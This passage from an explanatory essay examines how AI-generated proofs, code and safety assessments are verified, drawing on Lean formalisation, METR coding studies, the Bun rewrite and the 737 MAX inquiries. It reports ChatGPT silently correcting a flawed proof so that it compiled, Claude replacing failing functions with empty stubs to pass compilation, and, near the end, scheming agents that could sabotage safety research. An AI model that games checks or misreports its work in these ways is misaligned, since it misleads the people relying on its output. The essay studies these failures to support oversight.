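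Such mismatches are likely when an AI system keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The proof wrongly factorised the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without pointing out the error, and produced a Lean proof that compiled. This helps someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but an author who wants to know whether her own proof is right learns nothing from it and may think her proof has been checked.

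### Reading the statement

The person who checks a statement has far less to read than someone who checks the proof. For the Riemann proof, the five statements that Alpöge proved take up a little over twenty lines. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is essentially one of them:

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \ldots\},\quad s \neq 1 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

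The condition $s \neq 1$ is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, while Lean requires every function to have a value at every input.

Eigner and colleagues recommend testing a statement by changing part of it and seeing what happens, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* does this for the Riemann proof. The release also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function, and its authors had to write those statements themselves. Two of these statements need a strict inequality, because changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" would let in zeros with real part 0 and make the statement false.

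Sometimes the claim itself is unclear. Eigner and colleagues ran their checking system on the claim that the largest value of $x e^{-x}$, for $x \ge 0$, is 0.37. The exact maximum is $1/e$, or about 0.3679, so the system tested two readings. Lean disproved that the maximum is exactly 0.37 and proved that it rounds to 0.37, but only the claim's author can say which reading she meant.

Authors are well placed to check formal statements because they know what their theorems should say. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) uses AI to verify his own papers and gives instructions for others to do the same. Checking is much harder for a stranger who faces hundreds of AI-written papers. Asking several AI systems to compare the claim with the formal statement may catch some mistakes, but Eigner and colleagues point out that systems which misread a claim in the same way will agree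 with each other.

### When the definitions are new

The effort of checking a statement depends mainly on how many new definitions it uses, and little on how long the proof is. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check because other people had already built and vetted the definitions in Mathlib. The Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs concepts that Mathlib lacks. A formal version of the statement alone takes over 10,000 lines, according to Xena.

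The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of it. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, within an AI-generated library of over 250,000 lines. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

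This is good evidence against some mistakes. If a faulty definition had removed one of the building blocks from the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But if the definition of a simple group were too narrow, the theorem would cover fewer groups and still be true. Likewise, an extra entry in the list would weaken the theorem without making it false. Someone has to read the definitions to rule out these last two mistakes.

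Mathematicians can reuse checked definitions, so this work should take less effort as libraries grow. But if a bad definition enters a library, every later theorem that depends on it will mean something other than what its readers think. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are hopeful about large-scale formalisation but fear that a hasty effort would do lasting damage.

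For now, proofs are arriving faster than people check that they prove the intended statements. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer found in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that four days after OpenAI's October release, nobody had confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests for many of the papers, although he had no reason to expect them to fail.

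### A checked proof that nobody understands

Whether such a proof is enough depends on what people want it for. Some fast tests for prime numbers are guaranteed to be correct only if the Riemann hypothesis also holds for Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge's release proves that version too, so a programmer can now rely on these tests without understanding the proof.

Mathematicians usually want more from a proof than assurance that it is correct. Bastounis and colleagues argue that people care about the Riemann hypothesis largely because they hope to use the ideas in its proof elsewhere, and that few will look for those ideas in millions of lines of Lean. They quote a September 2026 declaration, initiated by 25 Fields Medalists, which says that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. Torres reports that the mathematician Terence Tao ranks new AI results by how "digested" they are and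 puts the Riemann proof at the undigested end. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting its ideas will take years.

Checking can also be less reliable when nobody understands the proof. Someone who follows a proof may notice that it never uses a difficult assumption, or that an argument she expected to be hard takes two lines, and suspect that the statement is weaker than it looks. These signs go unnoticed if nobody reads the proof. That hardly matters for the Riemann hypothesis, whose short statement experts have already examined, but it matters more for a theorem that rests on thousands of lines of new definitions, which people may also have misunderstood.

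### Exact specifications outside mathematics

A program can check other work in a similar way if someone can state exactly what would make it correct. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference schedule, which has no conflicts if it meets a fixed list of requirements about speakers and rooms. An organiser who spot-checks the list could easily miss a single conflict, but a simple program can check every requirement. Hospital staff rosters and the allocation of aircraft to gates have much the same form.

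In some calculations, random checks work well even though a single error matters. Suppose an AI system multiplies two large square matrices, $A$ and $B$, and reports the result as $C$. In a method called Freivalds' check, which Zhang and colleagues also discuss, the checker picks a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

If $C$ is wrong anywhere, the two sides differ at least half the time, so 20 tests miss an error less than once in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, ordinary matrix multiplication takes about a billion multiplications of individual numbers, while one test takes about three million. If only one entry of $C$ were wrong, a person who looked at 20 random entries would almost never find it. The test works because it combines many entries, so one wrong entry affects many of the possible results.

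Most critical work has only some parts that are this exact. Eigner and colleagues set out what a tool can establish in several fields, and the same division applies to schedules:

| Work | What a program can confirm | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether it says what the author meant |
| Schedule | It meets every listed requirement | Whether the list is complete |
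| Statistical analysis | The results are right for the given data and model | Whether these are the data and model the study describes, and whether they suit the question |
| Physical simulation | The numbers solve the simulated model | Whether the model and its settings match the real object |

Outside mathematics, a much larger share of the work usually remains for people. Two statistics programs may agree to six digits on the effect of a drug even though the researchers excluded patients who dropped out because of side effects. An engineer can solve a model of a bridge very accurately but use the wrong wind speed. A mathematician can work out what a theorem means from its definitions, but these researchers and engineers have to find out facts about patients and wind that no specification contains.

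Eigner and colleagues have built tools for mathematics and statistics, but they report only one trial, on two short mathematical claims. They accept that no tool can cover claims that nobody can express formally or that people have to test against the world. A hospital can formally specify that an alarm must sound within two seconds when a patient's oxygen falls below a set level, but not that the alarm will help the patient, which depends on whether the level is well chosen and whether a tired nurse responds.

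## Software, where parts pass and the whole may not

Programmers rarely prove that their software is correct, partly because nobody has stated exactly what it should do. Instead, they check it in pieces. They build a program out of modules, parts that interact only through agreed inputs and outputs, so that someone can change the code inside one without reading the others. They write tests, small programs that run some of the code and compare the result with the right answer. On most large projects, a colleague has to review a change before it becomes part of the program.

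Each of these checks can miss problems. A programmer can confirm that a module does what its description requires, but not that the description suits everyone who uses the module. A test covers only the inputs someone thought to try, and a program with 30 on-off settings has over a billion possible combinations. A reviewer can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for, such as a missing safeguard, but usually reads only the diff, which lists the lines a change adds and removes.

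Suppose a program monitors a machine, and one of its functions returns the machine's temperature in Celsius. Ana changes the function to return Fahrenheit and updates all the code that uses it. On the same day, Ben adds an alarm that goes off when the function returns more than 80. Each change is correct for the version its author started from. The changes affect different lines, so the tool that combines them reports no conflict. But the alarm now goes off above 80 °F, which is about 27 °C. Ben's test doesn't catch this because it replaces the real function with a stand-in that returns 85 and checks that the alarm sounds. A test that ran the alarm with the real function could have caught the mistake, but somebody would have had to think of writing it. A program with 100 modules has 4,950 pairs that could clash in this way.

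### Passing the tests and being fit for use

AI developers often measure a model's programming ability by the share of tasks on which its code passes the tests. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared this measure with a full review. METR took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, and 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task. METR then ran the agent's code through tests it hadn't seen, which the developers had written for their own solutions.

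The agent's code passed all the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of its solutions and judged none ready to use. However, 11 of the 15 had failed the tests, so only the other four show what the tests missed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting rules and two had other problems, such as code that was hard to maintain. In one, the main function was wrong even though every test passed. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four usable, about a third of the time the original developers took to do the tasks.

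Most of these faults were in things the tests were never meant to check. The reviewers also weren't the people who decide what the two projects accept, and both projects have unusually high standards.

METR (2026) therefore asked four maintainers, people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review AI-written code for three projects. The code was meant to solve 95 real problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that scores solutions with tests. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five AI models; 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. They didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written a change. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, to see how consistent maintainers are.

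The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human-written changes. METR treated this as the best score a model could reasonably reach, so a model got a score of 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its changes. Even with this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. After allowing for their inconsistency, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

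The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes: the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, it broke something elsewhere in the program, or it didn't solve the problem. Only the last two mean that the tests missed a malfunction. Untidy code can work now but cause trouble when someone has to change it later. Newer models also failed in milder ways. Maintainers accepted about as many changes from Claude Opus 4 as from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's rejected changes passed the tests and were just badly written.

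Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that a test written for one developer's solution may reject an equally good alternative. METR found few such cases. Maintainers reviewed solutions that had failed the tests for 27 of the problems, and found a valid solution to only one problem.

The gap may be smaller in practice, because the agents had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, as a human developer normally would. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. By February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to stop using the benchmark because of contamination, meaning models may have seen its problems or solutions in training. But the tasks were small. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, so a maintainer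 could take in a whole change at once.

The 68% approval rate also raises doubts about full review, because experts rejected about a third of the code that their own projects had accepted. They mostly disagreed about details, since they rated about 85% of the human-written changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. Still, one maintainer's approval is a noisy standard for judging whether the tests were right.

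### A reviewer that can look up the rest

A reviewer who reads only Ben's diff sees a sensible alarm. If she can open the rest of the program, and it already includes Ana's change, she can look up the temperature function and see that it returns Fahrenheit. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI gave an AI reviewer this ability. Most earlier attempts gave the model only the diff, sometimes with a few surrounding lines. This was fast, but the model often missed how a change interacted with code elsewhere.

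When the researchers let GPT-5 search the whole repository (all of the project's code) and run the code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. They added both abilities at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much access to the whole repository helped by itself. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on the same work, Trębacz (2025) reported that reviews with context from the whole repository were significantly better than reviews of the diff alone.

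People stop reading a reviewer that is often wrong. Trębacz and colleagues therefore wanted it to comment only when the expected benefit is greater than the cost. Suppose a comment is right with probability $p$, catching the bug saves $S$, checking the comment costs $V$, and a false alarm costs a further $F$. On average the comment is then worth

$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

For example, suppose catching a bug now saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes ten, and a false alarm does as much harm, through lost trust, as losing another five. A comment that is right half the time saves an average of $30 - 10 - 2.5$, or 17.5 minutes. One that is right a fifth of the time saves $12 - 10 - 4$, a loss of two minutes, so the reviewer should not post it. OpenAI accepted somewhat more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms. If its reviewer leaves no comments, a programmer can conclude only that it found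 nothing that met its confidence threshold for commenting. The researchers call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

At OpenAI, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate is 46% for changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% for changes written by people. So programmers find about half of the comments worth acting on, but these rates are weak evidence about safety. An author may make a harmless edit to satisfy the reviewer or ignore a comment about a real bug, and the rates leave out bugs that the reviewer missed.

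The reviewer and Codex also use the same underlying model, so they could share blind spots. OpenAI tested the reviewer on bugs that people had already confirmed, and varied how much it could think. With less thinking, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The test can't measure how many bugs both the model and the people had overlooked.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

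In 2026 several companies used AI agents to rewrite programs that were far too long for anyone to review line by line. One was Bun, which runs programs written in JavaScript and gets over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner translated it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rules out many common memory errors. Sumner created Bun and works for its owner, Anthropic. He used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The old program had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and he replaced it in 11 days in May, using up to about 64 copies of Claude at once.

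Sumner first spent three hours with Claude working out how each common pattern in the old code should look in Rust. He then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. One copy of Claude translated each file, and two others looked for bugs in the translation. Sumner gave the reviewers the changed lines without the translator's reasoning and told them to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the new code compiled without errors, but a reviewer noticed that it released a block of memory that another piece of software was still using.

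The rewrite added 1,009,272 lines. A person reading one line every two seconds, day and night, would need 23 days to finish. Sumner read the translation guide, checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences, and compared much of the old and new code side by side. When he found a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions and had Claude redo the work. For example, Claude was getting code to compile by replacing the functions that caused errors with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and a few hours later Claude stopped doing this.

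To check the program as a whole, Sumner relied on Bun's existing tests. They are written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, so they could run on both the original Bun and the rewrite. On one Linux system they made 1,386,826 comparisons. Before Sumner accepted the rewrite, every test passed on all six types of computer he used for testing, and he confirmed that none had been skipped.

Users and developers later found 19 things that had worked in the old version and no longer did. Anthropic also gives the number as 19, and Sumner has fixed them all. Most came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but do different things. In one case, the code ran a step inside a check that the step had succeeded. Zig runs such a check in every version of a program, but Rust leaves it out of the version that goes to users. The step was therefore left out too, which sometimes broke a feature that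 updates a web page while its author edits it. The version that developers use for testing still worked. Another regression added a stray "r" to package names on the screen.

Nineteen regressions in about a million lines is very few, and Sumner lists 128 bugs in the old version that the new one fixes. But the regression count comes from the company that made both the program and the AI system. There is independent evidence that people use the new version. The software developer Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files from Bun inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on millions of devices. Sumner says the tool started 10% faster on Linux but otherwise hardly anyone noticed the switch.

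### One component at a time

GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent to Rust more gradually. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before AI agents. He directed most of the work himself. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, reports that the rewrite took about three and a half months, $120,000 of AI use and roughly three weeks of Toub's own time, and produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

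The team replaced one component at a time in the version everyone was working on, and issued 135 releases along the way, more than one a day. The old and new parts had to work together throughout, so a clash between them could show up while most of the program was still old, and the team had to search only the latest few changes for the cause. Sumner considered this approach for Bun but rejected it because it requires a lot of temporary code to connect the two languages.

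Colleagues at GitHub reviewed the work and ran automatic tests. But InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 changes submitted for review, which works out at over 6,000 lines each. The human solutions in METR's follow-up averaged 17 lines. Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that no person read all 800,000 lines. GitHub (2026) reports that Copilot's command-line tool was running on the new code by the end of August.

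### What an old program provides

Both projects could check the whole program without anyone reading all of it, because a working version already existed. Engineer's Codex describes the old program as a specification for the new one. A developer can run both programs and see whether they agree, without having to write down the right answer for every input.

Comparing the new version's output with the original's can be more thorough than running tests. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who, in a smaller project, used AI agents to translate part of a program from C++ into about 25,000 lines of Rust. He required the two versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output and reported no regressions. The part was fairly self-contained and always gave the same output for the same input, so any difference meant a mistake. The comparison is harder for a program like Bun, whose output can depend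 on what other programs are doing at the time.

Checking a rewritten program against the old one catches only differences in the behaviour that somebody compares. Engineer's Codex warns that AI agents tend to miss the old system's hidden behaviour. Programs often do useful things that nobody planned or recorded. For example, Bun's old code ignored a leftover byte at the end of certain text files, but the first Rust version crashed on it. No test covered this, and a programmer writing a specification from memory would probably have left it out too.

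New programs don't come with such a standard. Engineer's Codex gives two examples, how an interface should feel and whether a feature needs to exist, which people often settle by trial and error. Someone has to decide what counts as correct before writing a test for it. If the same AI system writes both the program and the tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding, and the program can pass despite being wrong. The teams of AI agents that wrote sepsis programs had no old program to compare theirs with, and they often didn't try the finished program on patient records either. Bun's million comparisons are therefore good evidence about translating software but weak evidence about checking software that does something new.

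### Defects nobody has found

The 19 regressions in Bun are the ones that somebody noticed. Nobody can count the rest, and use without complaints puts only a loose limit on them. If a program runs $n$ times without failing, and these runs are typical of its use, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence). After a million runs without a failure, it could still fail three times in a million, which is 30 failures a day if people run it ten million times a day.

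Runs also show only how software handles what people have done so far, and an attacker looks for an unusual input that nobody has tried. Bun's developers therefore kept looking for defects after the rewrite. They carried out 11 rounds of AI security review and have a program that feeds strange inputs to the parts of Bun that read files. After 100 billion runs, that program has led to around 15 proposed fixes. These searches make some kinds of hidden defect less likely, but a program that feeds in strange inputs won't discover that an alarm uses the wrong temperature scale, because that mistake doesn't cause a crash.

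A later change can also expose a previously harmless defect. The old version of Bun could keep track of about 8.4 million file names, and it had a counting error that didn't matter because projects never reached it. Claude copied the error into Rust. Elsewhere in the code, Claude left a temporary number in place of the real one, which lowered the limit to 270,272 names. Some real projects have that many, and Bun crashed. A reviewer who compared the line containing the counting error with the original would have approved it because the two matched.

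## Accidents in systems whose parts had been checked

Engineers who build on an old design can have the same trouble Sumner had with Bun, where a defect did no harm until someone changed another part of the program. When this happens in an aircraft, investigators work out and publish who checked what. The Boeing 737 MAX is an especially well documented case. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it in March 2017 as a new version of an airliner from 1967. One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes.

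The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing therefore added a software function called MCAS, which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both accidents that sensor gave a falsely high reading, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the pilots could no longer recover.

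### Nobody assessed the whole function

After the second crash, the FAA asked NASA and nine other aviation authorities to help it review the certification. The resulting Joint Authorities Technical Review, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that nobody had assessed the safety of MCAS as one complete function. Boeing had described the system's purpose, inputs and logic in pieces across several documents, many of them revisions of 737 NG documents. Separate groups at the FAA each heard something about MCAS, but none could easily see what it could do.

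The relevant papers belonged to two certification plans, one for the stabiliser and one for the autopilot and its computers, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA at first kept the right to approve the main safety analysis in each plan. It handed approval of one to Boeing in December 2016 and of the other in January 2017, two months before it certified the aircraft. After the first crash, FAA staff wrote in a draft review that they had found no breach of the rules, but that an independent reviewer couldn't have worked out from the safety assessment how MCAS was linked to other systems.

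The rules required a manufacturer developing a new version of an old aircraft to assess each change and the areas that the change affected. The 737 MAX had the same angle-of-attack sensor as the 737 NG, and MCAS didn't affect the sensor, so nobody had to look at it again. But MCAS used the sensor's readings, so a wrong reading, which could cause false warnings on the older aircraft, could also move the stabiliser on the MAX. In Simon's terms, a weak interaction between two parts had become a strong one. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers also assess the areas that affect a change.

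### Four seconds

The FAA tells test pilots to wait before they correct a malfunction, usually allowing one second to notice it and three to react. Manufacturers seem to have turned this into an assumption about airline pilots, as the Joint Authorities Technical Review explains. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move

$$0.27 \times 4 \approx 1.1 \text{ degrees}$$

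Boeing expected a pilot to cope with this easily, but airline pilots, unlike test pilots, don't know which fault is coming. The reviewers found no studies that supported the FAA's figures. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected the event.

Other conclusions depended on this assumption. If pilots respond quickly, a false activation is less than catastrophic, and Boeing's rating of the hazard on that basis was too low to require a second sensor. If pilots also return the aircraft to balance each time, repeated activations are no worse than one. And if they treat a false activation as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they have already trained for, they hardly need to know that MCAS exists. Someone checking any one of these conclusions could have found the reasoning sound without asking where the four seconds came from. Bowkis and colleagues worry that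 safety assessments of AI systems could rest on a shared assumption in the same way.

Boeing tested false activations in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. The pilots in the accidents also had a shaking control column, which warns of a stall, and false speed and altitude readings. Even in the simulator, one test pilot in November 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. Boeing mentioned this in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA.

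Boeing also took a probability from one kind of analysis and used it in another. It had to show that a hazardous MCAS failure was no more likely than one in ten million. It multiplied the chance of the failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope (the range of speeds and manoeuvres it can fly). The failure itself could then be as likely as one in 10,000. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing which flight tests to run, and using it this way wasn't standard practice.

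### MCAS after the redesign

At first MCAS worked only at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the load on the aircraft were unusually high, and it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. The full movement takes about nine seconds at 0.27 degrees per second, so a pilot who responded in four seconds would stop it less than halfway through.

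Boeing analysed combinations of failures for Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of any version after C. Boeing regarded high speed as the critical case and concluded that adding low speeds didn't require a new analysis.

The analysis of sensor faults had a similar weakness. It covered only the worst combination, in which one sensor fails and the other gives a wrong reading. Boeing had already rated that combination catastrophic, so it didn't update the analysis when it added MCAS and missed what a single wrong reading could now do.

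On the morning of 30 March 2016, two leaders of the MAX programme approved the redesign. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed. The House committee couldn't establish whether the technical pilot knew about the redesign.

The two inquiries make it possible to reconstruct roughly what each person or group could see:

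| Who | What they could see | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| A Boeing engineer, December 2015 | That MCAS might depend on one sensor, which he or she asked about | The more powerful version, approved three months later |
| Boeing specialists and test pilots, June 2016 | That MCAS could activate repeatedly and that a sensor could fail | Evidence of how airline pilots respond to several alarms at once |
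| Boeing's chief project engineer | The redesign he was approving | That MCAS used one sensor, could activate repeatedly, and had defeated a test pilot |
| FAA certification engineers | Analyses of separate systems, with a summary of the hazards | An updated analysis of the final version |
| FAA staff who set training requirements | Limited information about MCAS | A full account of what it could do when it failed |
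| Most airline pilots | The procedure for a runaway stabiliser | Any mention of MCAS |

Boeing disputes part of this. It says it told the FAA many times that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff watched it do so on test flights. Both accounts may be true, since FAA staff could have known that MCAS worked at low speeds without knowing that the safety analysis didn't cover those speeds.

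The June 2016 discussion is evidence that bringing the specialists together is not enough by itself. After a test flight in which MCAS kept countering the pilot, an engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. The group considered faulty sensors and repeated activation but decided that no redesign was necessary because, like everyone else, they assumed pilots could manage.

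### A lander and a patrol aircraft

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999. Each of its three legs had a sensor that signalled contact with the ground, so that the software could switch off the engines. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) explains that the jolt of the legs unfolding, high above the surface, could produce the same signal. The software stored this signal, so it would have switched off the engines when it started to act on touchdown signals, at about 40 metres. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 50 miles per hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*.

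The legs unfolded normally, the sensors registered that movement, and the software switched off the engines after receiving a touchdown signal. The software's written requirements didn't mention false signals, so a reviewer who compared the code with them had little reason to object. A higher-level document prohibited using the sensors until the lander was close to the ground, so this was arguably also an ordinary software error. Engineers had unfolded the legs in a test of the whole lander, but the sensors were wired wrongly and no false signal appeared. They corrected the wiring but didn't repeat that part of the test.

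The lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody can be certain of the cause, but later ground tests supported this explanation, as SpaceRef reports.

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably escaped around the time of mid-air refuelling and touched a very hot air duct. The duct was part of the original design. Engineers later added a cooling system that kept the duct hot for much of each flight, and after that they added mid-air refuelling.

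Shortly before the accident, the manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed the Nimrod's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the aircraft was safe to fly. They divided the aircraft into zones, listed the hazards in each and rated them, but didn't recognise how dangerous the duct was. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified when it handed over its work. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, failed to check that BAE had rated the risks properly. Haddon-Cave thought many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

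Much of this was poor work within the zones, and a careful engineer who examined only the area around the duct might have found the danger. The Nimrod is therefore weaker evidence than the MAX that splitting an assessment hides hazards. But it shows that people can complete every stage of a divided assessment and accept the result while most of the judgements are missing.

### Leveson's alternative

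Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of the whole system. An engineer can test whether a valve opens reliably, but whether opening it is safe depends on what is in the pipe and what the rest of the plant is doing. Traditional methods mostly analyze what happens if a part breaks, but some accidents happen when no part has broken, and Leveson uses the Mars Polar Lander as an example.

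She treats safety as a problem of control. People, software and organisations all give commands based on their picture of what is going on, and an accident can happen when that picture is wrong. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with the commands and the feedback. It can include pilots, managers and regulators.
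3. For each command, ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out how each dangerous case could come about.

MCAS's command to lower the nose is dangerous if the nose isn't high. From there, STPA's fourth step leads analysts to consider a false sensor reading, whether or not the sensor is new, and a pilot who doesn't know what is moving the stabiliser. STPA also divides the work, but each piece includes a command and what it depends on, so analysts are less likely to miss a link between parts.

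Someone still has to understand the system well enough to draw the diagram, and STPA wouldn't have corrected the belief that pilots respond in four seconds. In their *STPA Handbook* (2018), Leveson and John Thomas say that in comparisons STPA found all the possible causes of accidents that older methods found, and many more. A longer list doesn't necessarily mean fewer accidents, especially if engineers have to decide which causes deserve attention.

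### Why flying is still so safe

Aviation became very safe while authorities certified aircraft piece by piece. In the five years before the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported, airliners worldwide had about one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. Most aviation authorities delegate some of their checking to manufacturers, and the reviewers said this doesn't in itself make aircraft less safe if the authority stays closely involved.

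This is a good reason to keep divided certification, though the record can't be credited to checks of separate parts alone. Manufacturers also fly the complete aircraft, add backup systems, and change designs after accidents. Checks of the whole aircraft may have caught many of the mistakes that checks of the parts missed. Some of the lessons from the MAX came after people had died. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes how Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and how the FAA appointed independent experts to evaluate the new design.

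Investigators also blamed incentives and withheld information. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a culture of concealment among the five main factors in the House report. Boeing wanted 737 NG pilots to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. In 2013, employees worried that calling MCAS a new function would mean more certification work and training, so they planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system. The House committee said it was hard to know whether Boeing's later omissions were deliberate deception or poor judgement.

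Dividing the work made omissions harder to notice, because each reviewer could assume that another had the missing information. But dividing the work better wouldn't have made Boeing share the ten-second result. Honest mistakes also mattered. As far as the inquiries show, the engineers who thought high speed was the critical case weren't hiding anything.

Case reports like these show that people can check parts, follow the rules and still miss a fatal interaction. They can't show how often this happens, because investigators study aircraft that crash, and nobody examines in the same detail the aircraft that flew safely after equally scattered assessments.

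Hindsight also makes the missed link look more obvious than it was. The House committee calls the 2015 question about a single sensor "remarkably prophetic", but it doesn't count the worried questions about other systems that never caused an accident. The MAX accidents involved a sensor, a piece of software and a pilot, and a system with 100 parts has 161,700 possible groups of three. Engineers didn't need to search them all to find this one, because they know to look for automatic controls that rely on one sensor, and Boeing's earlier version of MCAS, for a military tanker, used at least two. Researchers could test how visible the danger was by giving engineers the documents as they stood in 2016, mixed with those of aircraft that never crashed, and asking which design worries them most.

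## Judging from many studies whether an AI system is safe

Aircraft makers can test a whole plane in flight before it carries passengers, but a full test of an AI system that might be dangerous could itself do the harm. Developers therefore have to judge its safety using indirect evidence, such as tests in artificial settings and experiments on weaker models. There is a lot of this evidence. The August 2026 *Anthropic Risk Report*, for example, is 186 pages long. Hardly anyone can redo the work behind such a document, so in practice people have to check it in pieces.

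Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, explain why it is hard to judge from many studies whether an AI system is safe. They consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over the research on making AI systems safe. Agents and human researchers study the next, more capable agent and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the risk is low enough, developers release the new agent, and it helps assess its successor.

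The plan would fail if the agents sabotaged the research, or if nobody found a way to make the next agent safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that it could also fail when every agent works honestly:

1. Developers need an assessment that shows a low risk and is also calibrated, so that about one in 100 systems with an estimated risk of 1% turns out to be dangerous.
2. To produce one, somebody has to make judgements that people systematically get wrong. These include what a test result implies about behaviour outside the test, and how much many related results are worth together.
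3. Some errors will therefore go unnoticed, whether people do the work or agents trained on people's judgements do it.
4. Agents' errors will probably be harder to notice than people's.
5. Developers may release a dangerous system before later research exposes these errors.
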